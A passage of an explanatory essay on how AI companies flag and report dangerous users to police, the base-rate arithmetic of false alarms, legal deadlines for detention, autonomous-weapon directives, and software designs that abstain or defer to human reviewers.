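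O'Leary said the company had started changing its criteria several months before her letter, so the killings may not have caused the main change. In the letter, she did promise further measures in response to the killings, including direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the resulting procedure. Automated tools flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. The wording of the test has therefore hardly changed, but reviewers can now decide that a risk meets it on less explicit evidence.

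OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many of the referrals were correct. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year. Those reports concern existing material or conduct, so an investigator can check them.

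### False reports among hundreds of millions of users

According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that 50 of 500 million users will carry out a serious attack within a year, and that the automated system flags 80% of these future attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then use either strict or flexible criteria to decide which flagged users to report. All these figures are invented except the rough number of users.

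| | Future attackers | Other people | Share who are future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | about 500 million | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the automated system | 40 | 500,000 | 0.008% |
| Reported under strict criteria | 32 | 500 | 6% |
| Reported under flexible criteria | 36 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

The automated system wrongly flags one user in a thousand, or half a million harmless people. Reviewers applying the strict criteria clear 99.9% of them, which is extremely good, but 94% of the reports are still wrong.

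Under the flexible criteria, reviewers report four more attackers to the police, but also 4,500 more harmless people. Only about one in 1,100 of these extra reports is correct, so the flexible criteria are worthwhile only if failing to report an attacker is more than about 1,100 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. Overall, 0.7% of reports under these criteria are correct, but that figure is misleading because it includes the 32 attackers whom reviewers would have reported anyway.

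The extra police visits may be justified. Suppose that a massacre is 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit. If visits always prevented attacks, a visit would be justified when the chance of an attack was above 0.01%. The extra reports, at about 0.09%, are well above that threshold. If a visit would prevent only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to 0.1% and the extra reports fall just short. The answer depends on how often a police visit prevents an attack, and nobody seems to have that figure.

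With the same weights, jail has a higher threshold than a visit. If needlessly jailing someone for a month is 500 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for a month's detention is 500/10,500, or about 5%. Milder responses can have very low thresholds. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that repeated cases might lead to a temporary pause of the account. Needlessly ending a novelist's chat does far less harm than needlessly sending police to the novelist's home.

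A company that calculates a very low threshold for police visits should still doubt its inputs. With slightly heavier weights, the formula would justify sending officers to all half a million people flagged in the example, because it treats *A* as fixed. But each false report does more harm as the number of them grows, since officers checking one user cannot check another. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of public policy in Britain, told the public inquiry into the Southport murders that it would be impractical to report every piece of hate speech the site removes. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to get help.

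Some police visits will go badly wrong. When OpenAI first disclosed its policy, critics quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* warned that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. The article also describes the risk of "swatting", in which someone impersonates another person and types threats so that the police will raid the victim's home.

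### What referrals have led to

A few referrals have become public, though they don't show how often companies are right. In one, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old man who had described in detail how he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from owning guns, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report citing the German newspaper Bild. Reporting him seems right under any plausible weighting of a false alarm against a miss, whether or not he would have carried out the plan.

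A Florida case is less clear. In September 2026, a woman who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a diary allegedly wrote that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's safety system flagged the conversation, the company's reviewers contacted the authorities, and deputies detained her at home, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. She is charged with making a written threat. A conviction would establish that she wrote the threat, but not that she would have carried it out.

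The clearest false alarm came in December 2026. A man in Namyangju, South Korea, angry at Claude's answers, had threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic reported him to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers searched his flat for explosives on 2 December while, according to local reports, a tactical unit stood by. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that they found nothing dangerous and closed the case. The man told police he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that the search came eight days after the threat, which would have been far too late if he had been serious and already in California.

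Most people would want a company to report a bomb threat with a named target, so this false alarm does not show that Anthropic's threshold was wrong. But Anthropic was also the target. Its staff would have suffered the consequences of a miss, while the false alarm mostly harmed the man in Namyangju.

### How one notorious miss moves a threshold

A company that reports too few people now risks lawsuits and new legislation. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa after the Tumbler Ridge killings, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. Victims' families and others began to sue. British Columbia filed its own suit in a Californian federal court on 21 September 2026, the 38th there over the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI*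 (Sharma, 2026).

The province claims that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, relying on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. The province also alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders declined. OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge suits.

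In another suit, a San Francisco woman who says her former partner stalked her alleges that OpenAI's moderation tools flagged his account over mass-casualty weapons, and that the company restored it after a human review. Police later arrested him over bomb threats, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*.

Pressure of this kind pushes companies toward reporting. A miss that ends in a massacre leaves publicly known victims and a record of who decided what, while someone who has had a needless visit from the police may prefer that nobody hears about it. If a company weighs only the harm to itself, *M* includes lawsuits, new laws and public disgrace, while *A* is close to zero, so its threshold will be lower than if it gave users' interests their full weight. Before Tumbler Ridge, companies may have been biased against reporting, since they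 risked losing customers they reported to the police, and few outsiders would ever have learned of a miss.

The killings are weak evidence about where the threshold should be. Everyone already knew that school shootings were terrible, so one more should hardly change *M*. It could help estimate *p*, the probability that a user who writes such things will attack someone, but only together with the number of similar users who never hurt anybody. If OpenAI banned 2,000 people for comparable chats and one of them went on to kill, *p* is about 0.05%. If it banned 20, *p* is about 5%, and the strict test was a serious mistake.

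Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government when O'Leary wrote her letter, and British Columbia plans to amend its complaint once it obtains them. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who heads the company's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that legal experts make these judgements and that the process has improved since the attack. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, with examples and data, in early 2027. To test Fishman's claim, readers would need the number of users whom reviewers considered reporting but did not report, and the number of referrals in which the police found no threat.

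## Failing to decide, and what happens to the person meanwhile

OpenAI's managers considered the Tumbler Ridge user and decided not to call the police. If the automated flag had instead sat in a queue that nobody opened, the police would still have heard nothing and the town would have been in the same danger, but nobody would have decided anything.

A failure to decide occurs when no one makes a choice in time and the outcome is left to the default. Someone who decides not to act has made a choice in time and can explain it. A system that abstains gives an output that its designers planned for, and if the case then goes to a person who decides in time, nothing has failed. A miss is a wrong outcome, which someone may or may not have chosen, so one case can be both a miss and a failure to decide. If the police never open the file on a dangerous man and he attacks someone, they have failed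 to decide about him and have also missed him.

The difference affects what an agency should fix. A lower threshold for reporting might have changed what OpenAI's managers did, but it would not help with an unread file, which someone has to be assigned to read by a deadline.

### How decisions fail to happen

A referral can go to the wrong office. In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. The FBI's background check found a recent drug arrest, and an examiner needed the police report to see whether it barred him from owning a gun. The arrest record named the wrong agency, so her enquiries never reached the police force that had the report. American law lets a dealer complete a sale if the FBI has not answered within three business days, so Roof collected the pistol. In June he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director, James Comey, later said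 the check should have stopped the sale.

People can also assume that a colleague is dealing with the case. In April 2012, federal drug agents in San Diego questioned a student, Daniel Chong, and told him he would soon go home. They put him back in a holding cell and left him there for nearly five days without food or water. The Justice Department's inspector general found that several employees had seen or heard him and assumed whoever put him there would come back.

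Neither case involved predictive software, but a flag from such software passes through similar offices and can get lost in the same ways. A decision can also come too late to matter, as when Korean police searched a flat for explosives eight days after the threat. The person or machine responsible can also fail to choose between two options.

### Buridan's Principle

In an old puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey midway between two equal bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) generalized the puzzle into a mathematical claim that no mechanism can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on an input that varies continuously.

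One bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. The donkey starts at a point *x* between them, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is its position after time *t*.

1. The donkey can start anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1.
3. The donkey's position at time *t* depends continuously on where it started, so the position cannot jump when the starting point changes very slightly.
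4. A quantity that changes continuously from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between.
5. Therefore, for any *t*, some starting points leave the donkey between the bales at time *t*.

Continuity also means that there is a range of such starting points for any *t*, including a *t* long enough for the donkey to starve. The argument applies however the donkey chooses, so being cleverer would not help it.

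The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Lamport notes that physicists generally expect any meaningful theory to satisfy it, though no experiment of finite precision could prove or refute it. Quantum mechanics is the most likely exception because some of its measurements give only discrete values. Lamport analyses one quantum device that seems to escape the principle and finds that it does not, but he says he has no general proof.

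One proposed way out of the argument is a rule for hard cases, such as "if you can't decide, stop" or "if you can't decide, refer it to someone else". Lamport replies that the donkey must then decide whether it can decide, which raises the same problem. A system designed to abstain therefore has its own borderline cases, between answering and abstaining.

Coin tosses have the same weakness. An official who tosses a coin only when she is stuck must first conclude that she is stuck. She would avoid this by tossing a coin in every case, whatever the evidence. Random noise doesn't guarantee a decision either. Small vibrations will topple a ball that someone tries to balance on a knife edge, but a vibration is as likely to hold up a falling ball as to push over a balanced one. Lamport accepts that noise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but the donkey could still starve by accident.

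The best objection is that nobody has ever found a donkey starved to death between two bales of hay. Lamport agrees that the range of starting points that leads to fatal indecision is usually too small to matter. But a donkey has days to choose, and a driver who hesitates at a railway crossing may have only seconds. Lamport leaves open whether this kind of indecision has ever killed a driver, partly because no accident investigator would think to look for it.

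Computer designers had to deal with failures to decide in time. When an outside device signals a processor, it changes a voltage from, say, 0 to 5 volts, and the processor may read the wire halfway through the change. A circuit called an arbiter must then settle on one of the two values. If it hasn't done so before the next instruction starts, a level of 2.5 volts can spread through the machine, and some circuits will read it as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week because of this.

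Engineers cannot remove the risk, so they give the arbiter more time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially. If the chance is *P*₀ at the start and τ is a constant of the circuit, the chance at time *t* is

*P*₀e^(−*t*/τ).

Waiting for ten times τ divides the chance that the arbiter is still undecided by about 22,000, so designers can use a short wait to make indecision much less likely than an ordinary breakdown.

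Software that compares a stored score of 0.63 with a threshold of 0.64 doesn't stall in this way, because both numbers are already digital. Continuous input enters earlier, when a camera turns light into numbers, and the extra time engineers allow at that stage makes the chance of failure negligible. Buridan's Principle therefore explains almost none of the waiting in detention cases. Most of that waiting comes from unread files and crowded court lists.

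Buridan's Principle may help explain why officials hesitate. In his note on the paper *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychologist's study of how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. Under the psychologist's formula, this time grew without limit as the alternatives became equal. The data fitted the formula perfectly, but the curve in the psychologist's paper stopped at a finite height, and the paper never mentioned the difference.

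When the probability is *A*/(*A* + *M*), acting and not acting have the same expected harm, so an official who is stuck between them loses nothing on average by choosing either. Unless new evidence is coming, she has a good reason to stop deliberating, because further delay only adds to the harm.

### What the default does to the person

Another of Lamport's examples shows how to make indecision safer. A driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road must go left or right, and at full speed some approaches lead to a crash. A driver who can brake may still take a long time to choose, but will not crash in the meantime. Braking helps because waiting in a stopped car harms nobody, whereas keeping a person in a cell until a decision is made harms that person.

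The least harmful default therefore depends on where the person is. Suppose an officer stops someone in the street after a face recognition alert, and the identity check doesn't come back. Holding them for a few minutes does little harm, but the harm grows with time, and it falls on an innocent person if the alert was wrong. Letting them go may free a wanted person who could hurt someone, though the police still have the warrant and know where they last saw the suspect. A short wait followed by release usually does the least harm. American law takes a similar approach to traffic stops. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not, without reasonable suspicion, prolong a completed stop to wait for a drug-sniffing dog, even by seven or eight minutes.

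For someone already in custody, the threshold formula gives a rough time limit. Let *a* be the harm of one day in custody to a harmless person, and let *p* and *M* be, as before, the probability that the person is dangerous and the cost of a miss. If nobody decides for *t* days, a default of custody has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*at*, while a default of release has an expected cost of at most *pM*. Custody can be the less harmful default only while

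*t* < *pM*/[(1 − *p*)*a*].

The median respondent to Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought a month in jail was as bad as an aggravated assault, so we can take *M* to be 30 days of *a*. The limit is then about 22 hours for a Kentucky defendant with a violence flag and a 3% risk, and about 13 days for the defendant with the 30% rating. Even these limits favour custody, because they assume that a dangerous person would attack someone before anyone decided. A court that fears a killing would get a much longer limit at the same probability, so a fixed deadline needs some procedure for extending it.

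When a system warns of an imminent attack, the default should instead be a precaution. If a camera system reports a gun at a school and nobody looks at the alert, doing nothing leaves the pupils to bear all the harm if the gun is real. But nearly all such alerts will be false, so the precaution has to be one that a school can tolerate many times a year. Locking the outer doors until someone has looked at the picture might be acceptable, but sending armed police, as happened over the bag of crisps in Baltimore County, is not.

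### Deadlines in law

American courts first addressed the problem of people staying in jail by default by requiring somebody to make a decision. In Florida in the early 1970s, a prosecutor could charge a person without asking a judge, and the person could then sit in jail for a month or more before any judge considered whether there were grounds for the arrest. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a judge must promptly rule on probable cause for anyone jailed after an arrest without a warrant.

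The word "prompt" turned out to be too vague. Riverside County in California aimed to hold these hearings within two days but did not count weekends or holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or a week at Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Court voted five to four to set a general limit of 48 hours. A shorter delay can still be unlawful, such as when the police use the time to find evidence that would justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government must show an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend does not qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have set the limit at 24 hours.

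The rule has two large gaps. It does not cover people arrested on a warrant, because a judge has already found probable cause, so it could not have shortened Angela Lipps's months in custody. The Court also did not say that a person must be released after 48 hours without a decision. English law is clearer on this point. Police in England and Wales must normally release a suspect whom they have not charged within 24 hours, and a named person must decide on each extension. For more serious offences, a senior officer can extend the time to 36 hours and magistrates can extend it to 96, with longer limits in terrorism cases.

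A detainee can also demand a decision by petitioning for habeas corpus, a court order that makes the jailer justify the detention. People not covered by the 48-hour rule can use it, including those in immigration custody. But the detainee has to file the petition, usually with a lawyer's help. A federal statute normally gives the jailer three days to answer but sets no fixed deadline for the judge's ruling.

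Deadlines fail when officials can leave delays out of the count. New York requires prosecutors to be ready for trial within six months in most felony cases. But Kalief Browder, arrested at 16 over a stolen backpack, spent about three years in jail on Rikers Island before prosecutors dropped the case in 2013. Jennifer Gonnerman explained in The New Yorker in 2014 that if prosecutors asked for one more week and the crowded court's next free date was six weeks away, only one week counted toward the limit.

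### A weapon that cannot finish

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

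In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that the weapon should "seek" input. "Obtain" is the better verb, because a weapon can seek input without obtaining it if the operator never answers. Other changes made the text less strict. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, compares the two versions and notes that the earlier one required measures to "ensure" this behaviour. The 2023 version also added the limit on area.

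In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive, to be ready within 90 days and reviewed every year. The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the wording may have changed since. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if it cut testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

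A jail that keeps holding someone is continuing an action, much like a weapon that keeps pursuing a target. By the directive's logic, a jail that has passed its time limit should release the person or obtain a new decision before continuing to hold them. The comparison has limits, because stopping is not always safe for a weapon either. If the weapon is defending a ship against a missile, stopping may let the missile sink the ship.

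Speed is also the main argument for reversing the weapon's default. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026. The guidance describes current practice as a human initiating each action, but envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. With those systems, an attack could go ahead because the person responsible was distracted and didn't stop it, whereas under current practice the same distraction would mean that no attack begins. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

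An operator who does make a decision can still get it wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions, though he thinks software that pointed out contradictions in his information might have helped.

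### Should people go free when time runs out?

The main reason to release people when a decision is late is that the state can prevent the delay and the detainee can't. The state can hire another clerk or open a court on Sunday. If the default is custody, an office also faces no consequences for being slow. The Justice Department reported in 2023 that Louisiana had held more than a quarter of the prisoners it released in early 2022 past their release dates, about a quarter of those by at least 90 days. These people had finished their sentences, so the state had no remaining reason to hold them. If the office had been required to release them on time even with the paperwork unfinished, it would have had a strong reason to finish it.

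But the victims of a released person can't prevent the delay either. The people Roof murdered had no part in the FBI's failure to find a police report, and nobody had judged him safe to own a gun. Late cases may also be more dangerous than average. Roof's check took time because he had an arrest to look up, while a buyer with no record usually gets an answer within minutes. Applying the average risk to everyone whose case is late could therefore underestimate the danger, unless the office checks the most worrying cases first.

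Deadlines may also produce careless decisions. A magistrate with forty files and one hour left can approve all forty detentions and still meet every deadline. This is better than leaving the files unread, because a lawyer can challenge a signed order, but it may not help the people in the cells that night.

Release is the better default for someone in custody, if a judge can extend the detention for reasons specific to that person. A judge needs only minutes to do so when the danger is obvious, as with a man who has just threatened to kill a witness. The remaining risk comes from people like Roof, where the evidence of danger is in a record that nobody has found. Supervised release would reduce that risk, and so would an alarm before the deadline. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered something similar for anti-drone equipment in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's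 Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every required approval must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, and a request that gets no answer in 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. Thirty days would be far too long for a person in a cell, but the method would work just as well with a 24-hour limit.

Federal bail law already sets a default for one case in which officials fail to decide. When a court finds that an arrested person who is on probation may flee or be dangerous, it can hold them for up to ten working days while the probation authorities decide whether to take them into custody. If the authorities do nothing in that time, the court must apply the ordinary rules to decide whether to release or detain the person.

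## Designing a system that can abstain

Developers can build software that abstains when a case is unclear and refers it to a named reviewer. Even if the reviewer acts in time, a referral creates work for them and makes the person under assessment wait. It is worthwhile only if the reviewer is likely to prevent enough mistakes to justify the work and the delay.

### Chow's rule and the cost of a referral

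The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 after working on machines that read printed characters. Suppose any wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. If *p* is the probability that "yes" is correct, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for answering "yes" and *p* for answering "no". Abstaining has the lowest expected penalty when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

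If *c* is 0.2, the machine answers "no" when the probability of "yes" is below 20%, answers "yes" when it is above 80%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need an exact probability. For example, 88% and 96% both lead to "yes". If *c* is above one half, the machine should never abstain, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

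Detention needs a version of Chow's rule in which false alarms and misses can have different costs. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of the rule, which is to abstain whenever the expected cost of answering is at least the cost of abstaining. As before, let *A* and *M* be the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and let *R* be the cost of a referral.

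| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*)*A* |
| Do nothing | *pM* |
| Refer | *R* |

Referring is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *R*/*M*, and better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*A*. An official should therefore refer when

*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*A*.

No probability satisfies this condition unless *R* is less than *AM*/(*A* + *M*). That limit is the expected loss from deciding immediately in the hardest case, where *p* equals the two-action threshold *A*/(*A* + *M*).

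For example, we can measure all three losses in days of jail. Suppose a needless detention lasts ten days, so *A* is 10. Let *M* be 30, the median answer for an aggravated assault in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. Without referral, the court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. If a referral counts as 2 days, the court refers everyone whose risk is between 7% and 80% and decides the other cases at once.

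That figure of 2 includes the reviewer's work and mistakes, but not the wait. Each day the person waits in custody adds 1 to *R*.

| Days in custody before review | *R* | Refer when the probability is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7% and 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% and 70% |
| 3 | 5 | 17% and 50% |
| 5 | 7 | 23% and 30% |
| 6 | 8 | never |

Referring the defendant with the 30% rating is better than detaining them immediately only if the review takes less than five days. An agency that wants to refer more people has to review them faster or let them wait at home, where a dangerous person may do harm before the review.

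Chow assumed that the machine's probabilities were exactly right. His rule performs badly when they contain large errors, according to work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). A tool that overstates everyone's risk will refer people whom the court should release, and detain people whom it should refer.

### What a reviewer can find out

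The example treats the reviewer's mistakes as a small, fixed part of *R*. In practice they can be the largest part, and they depend on whether the reviewer can learn anything missing from the software's data.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the event itself. More information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), which is about medicine, notes that two patients with identical values in the best possible model may still have different outcomes, and that this does not invalidate the prediction.

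Uncertainty about identity is epistemic, meaning that more information can reduce it. An officer who doubts a face match can take fingerprints, so referring the case to an officer can remove nearly all of the error. But much of the uncertainty about future violence will remain however carefully anyone reads the file. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make this point about predictions of reoffending in *Unequal Uncertainty*, writing that a judge who decides without the software's prediction "has no better access to the future outcome than the model".

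In the example, at a probability of 25%, an immediate decision has an expected loss of 7.5 whether the court detains or releases. A reviewer who only rereads the same file still faces a probability of 25%, so her decision has the same expected loss, and the wait adds to it. The referral moves the decision from the software to the reviewer without making an error less likely.

Suppose instead that she interviews the defendant, and that interviews let her recognise 80% of dangerous people and clear 90% of harmless ones. The expected cost of her mistakes is then

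(0.75 × 0.10 × 10) + (0.25 × 0.20 × 30) = 2.25.

Referral is now the better choice as long as her work and the wait together cost less than 5.25.

Whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on the time available. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), which includes an application to parole boards, cites Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's suggestion that classifying uncertainty as reducible or irreducible may depend on what someone can reduce immediately. A clerk can request a defendant's record from another county, but a judge who must rule in ten minutes may have to treat the uncertainty about its contents as irreducible.

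Judges sometimes have information that the software lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, with the predictions of many models that fit the data about equally well. In about 18% of cases, none of the models predicted what the judge did. Some of these decisions rested on records from outside the county or on details that came out at the hearing. For example, in two family assault cases with the same class of charge, the judge granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because of how severe the assaults were. Cases like these are good candidates for referral, although the study doesn't show that the extra information improved the judges' decisions. The researchers attribute some of the unpredicted decisions to noise.

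### Learning to defer

Under Chow's rule, software refers cases in which its prediction is uncertain, even if the reviewer would find them just as hard. Learning to defer aims to refer the cases in which a human is likely to do better. Its developers need past cases that record both the correct outcome and the human's decision. In one version, they train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict when the human will be wrong, and the system compares the two for each new case. It may keep an uncertain case that the reviewer would also find hard, and refer one in which the software's prediction is fairly certain but the reviewer is almost always right.

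For pretrial violence, the training data would have to show how often judges are right, which nobody can observe for the people they detain. There may also be few cases worth deferring to a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only a small fraction of bail judges in one American city outperformed an algorithm, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

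Learning to defer usually also assumes that reviewers do equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this assumption in two steps. They first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, focusing on a condition that appeared in about 3% of the training images. When the methods could refer a tenth of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the images showing the condition, so these rare cases would be heavily over-represented among those the reviewer saw.

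The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants who saw equal numbers of each classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw nine smooth galaxies in every ten images. The same thing happened in reverse when most galaxies were non-smooth. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

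People paid to sort galaxies online are poor stand-ins for judges, and the explanation for the effect is tentative. But if the effect carries over, a reviewer whose files nearly all concern harmless people would start to see some of them as dangerous, so the referrals would also produce false alarms. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would cost an agency almost nothing.

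### Selective classification

A simpler design, called selective classification, lets the software answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold, regardless of the reviewer's abilities. Researchers judge it by its coverage, the share of cases the software answers, and by the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too.

"Confidence" normally means how far a predicted probability is from 50%, which is a poor guide to when a system should abstain if violence is rare. The New Mexico defendants with the highest new-arrest score and a violence flag had about a 7% chance of a new violent felony charge. A well-calibrated model would therefore predict "not violent" for each of them with very high confidence and would not abstain, even though the example's weights for each outcome put them close to the threshold for referral.

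An overall error rate can also hide bad results for the rarer group. If 3% of people are violent, software that calls everyone safe is wrong only 3% of the time but misses every violent person. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) avoids this by setting one limit on the error rate for people who would reoffend and another for people who would not. Both rates are calculated only among people who receive an answer.

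One method puts two cut-offs on a risk score and abstains on everyone between them. It checks every pair of cut-offs against past cases with known outcomes and keeps the pairs with strong evidence that both error rates are within the set limits. It then combines those pairs to answer as many cases as possible. The user chooses how certain to be that both limits will hold for future cases, for instance 95%. The guarantee holds even if the score predicts poorly, because the method then abstains on more people.

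Rava and Gang tried this on 1,000 random splits of the COMPAS data, with a 25% limit on each error rate. A standard method that had to classify everyone typically kept one error rate below 25% but left the other well above it. With abstention, both rates were typically below 25%.

The number of abstentions depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. In one simulation, the scores formed two bell curves whose averages were two standard deviations apart, and both limits were 10%. The method abstained on 42% of cases, compared with 19% for an ideal rule based on the true curves. When the averages were three standard deviations apart, the method abstained on fewer than 2%.

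Pretrial violence scores overlap far more than that. The Public Safety Assessment's violence score had an AUC of 0.664 in Kentucky. If the scores followed two such bell curves, their averages would be only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Even the ideal rule would then have to abstain on about 81% of defendants to meet limits of 25%, and on about 99.9% to meet limits of 10%. The real score has only six values, so these figures are rough, but a court that set strict limits on a tool of this quality would send nearly every defendant to a judge.

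The remaining flags would also be unreliable. Suppose both error rates are 25% and the software answers equally often for violent and harmless people. It would then flag 75% of the violent people it gives an answer for and 25% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. At a 3% base rate, about 8% of its high-risk answers would be correct.

A system can also have reason to abstain when it has plenty of evidence. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, imagine 100 people who are identical in every recorded respect, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome being predicted. Predicting either "yes" or "no" for the whole group would be wrong for half of it. Their classifier abstains in such cases because the evidence rules out both answers.

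Abstaining is sensible if the software has to output "yes" or "no". But a court deciding about detention needs a probability, which the software would withhold by abstaining, and 50 out of 100 similar people is a good basis for one. With *A* at 10 and *M* at 30, a 50% risk is well above the 25% threshold, so the court should detain the person unless the loss from a referral is less than 5.

O'Neill and Costello report that on COMPAS and two other datasets, their classifier was more accurate than three standard models on the groups for which it made predictions. But they built and tested it on the same full datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform on new defendants.

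### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. For a defendant, the set might contain only "violent", only "not violent", or both, which amounts to abstaining. The developer chooses the coverage, which is the share of sets that should contain the true outcome. Higher coverage requires larger sets, so the system will abstain more often.

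To get 90% coverage, a developer takes past cases that weren't used to train the model and looks up the probability the model gave to the actual outcome of each. Suppose that probability was at least 25% in nine cases out of ten. For each new defendant, the set then includes every outcome with a probability of at least 25%. Someone with a 10% risk of violence gets "not violent", and someone with an 80% risk gets "violent". The defendant with the 30% rating gets both.

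The method works with any model, even a bad one. Its only assumption, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), is that the past and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that no one could tell them apart if they were shuffled together. A change in policing or in the kinds of people brought to court would violate this assumption.

As Rava and Gang point out, the coverage guarantee does not control the error rate among cases that receive a single answer. Suppose the software produces 1,000 sets, of which 800 contain both outcomes and so must be correct. If the other 200 each give a single answer and 100 of them are wrong, coverage is still 90%, even though half of the single answers are wrong.

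Richard Berk and a colleague proposed these sets for criminal justice in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020). In one of their examples, a set at 80% coverage contains only an arrest for a violent crime, and they put the odds of such an arrest at 4 to 1. Coverage alone does not justify those odds, because the 80% is an average over everyone's sets, and the sets that contain only a violent-crime arrest may be right much less often.

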